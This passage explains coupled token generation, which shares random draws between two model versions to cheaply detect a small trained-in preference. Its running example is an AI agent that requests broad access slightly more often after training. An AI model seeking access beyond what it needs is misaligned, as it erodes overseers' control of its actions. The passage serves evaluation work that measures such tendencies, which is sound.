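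### Sharing the random draws

Comparisons become cheaper still if both sides use the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed this method for comparing models. Suppose a tester suspects that a round of training gave the permission agent its preference of 0.1. The old version requests broad access in 50% of runs and the new one in 52.5%. With independent runs, both shares are uncertain, so the tester needs

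n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.525 × 0.475)/0.025²,

or about 6,300 runs of each version.

Most of that effort goes into averaging out irrelevant disagreements between runs. If the tester pairs the runs at random, only the new version requests broad access in 26.25% of pairs, and only the old version does in 23.75%. The evidence for a preference is the difference of 2.5 percentage points.

Shared draws remove almost all of the disagreements. In the Gumbel-max method, let L be the draw for "broad" minus the draw for "narrow". At a temperature of 1, the old version picks "broad" when L is above 0, and the new one picks it when L is above −0.1. They disagree only when L falls between −0.1 and 0, which happens in 2.5% of pairs, and in those pairs the new version always picks "broad". Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that disagreements go in only one direction for any sampler in which, roughly, a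 draw that selects a token still selects it after that token's probability rises.

In 240 pairs, the tester can expect an average of six disagreements. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only 3.1% of the time, so that result would be significant at the 5% level. But 240 pairs produce at least six disagreements only about 55% of the time. The paired test needs about 315 pairs, or 630 runs, to reach the 80% power that the independent test reaches with roughly 12,600 runs.

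If arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, a single disagreement would prove that the two versions had different probabilities, and 64 pairs would have an 80% chance of producing at least one. In practice, a BF16 perturbation of 0.084 could by itself cause disagreements in about 2% of pairs, nearly as many as the preference causes. The tester should therefore use batch-invariant kernels and still check that the disagreements favour one side, since those caused by noise would go in both directions if the perturbations did.

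The same arithmetic applies to one model with two prompts. The tester could give the broad permission to tool A in one prompt and to tool B in the other, and use the same draws for both. The preference then changes the gap between the two tools' scores by 0.2 between prompts, so the choices disagree in 5% of pairs and about 160 pairs are enough. This assumes that the swap changes nothing else that affects the scores.

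The measured savings are smaller. With coupling, comparing Llama models of one and three billion parameters took 40% fewer samples on computer science questions answered with a single letter. The largest saving in the experiments was 75%, for very similar models, and there was essentially no saving for very different ones. Shared draws also become less useful in long answers once the two texts have diverged.

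Coupling doesn't change the average difference between two models, but it changes how often each one beats the other, which can alter a ranking of several models. In a comparison of answers to 500 chat questions, Llama-3.1-8B tied with an 8-bit version of itself under independent sampling but ranked first alone under coupling. A tester should therefore report the difference in rates rather than the number of wins.

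Coupling requires next-token probabilities, or direct control of the sampler and its random draws, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a tester with that access doesn't need coupling for a choice between two single tokens, because the probabilities already give the exact difference. Coupling is more useful when an agent writes before it acts. Only the provider can run such a test on a hosted reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra, because outside testers can't see its log-probabilities or control its sampling.
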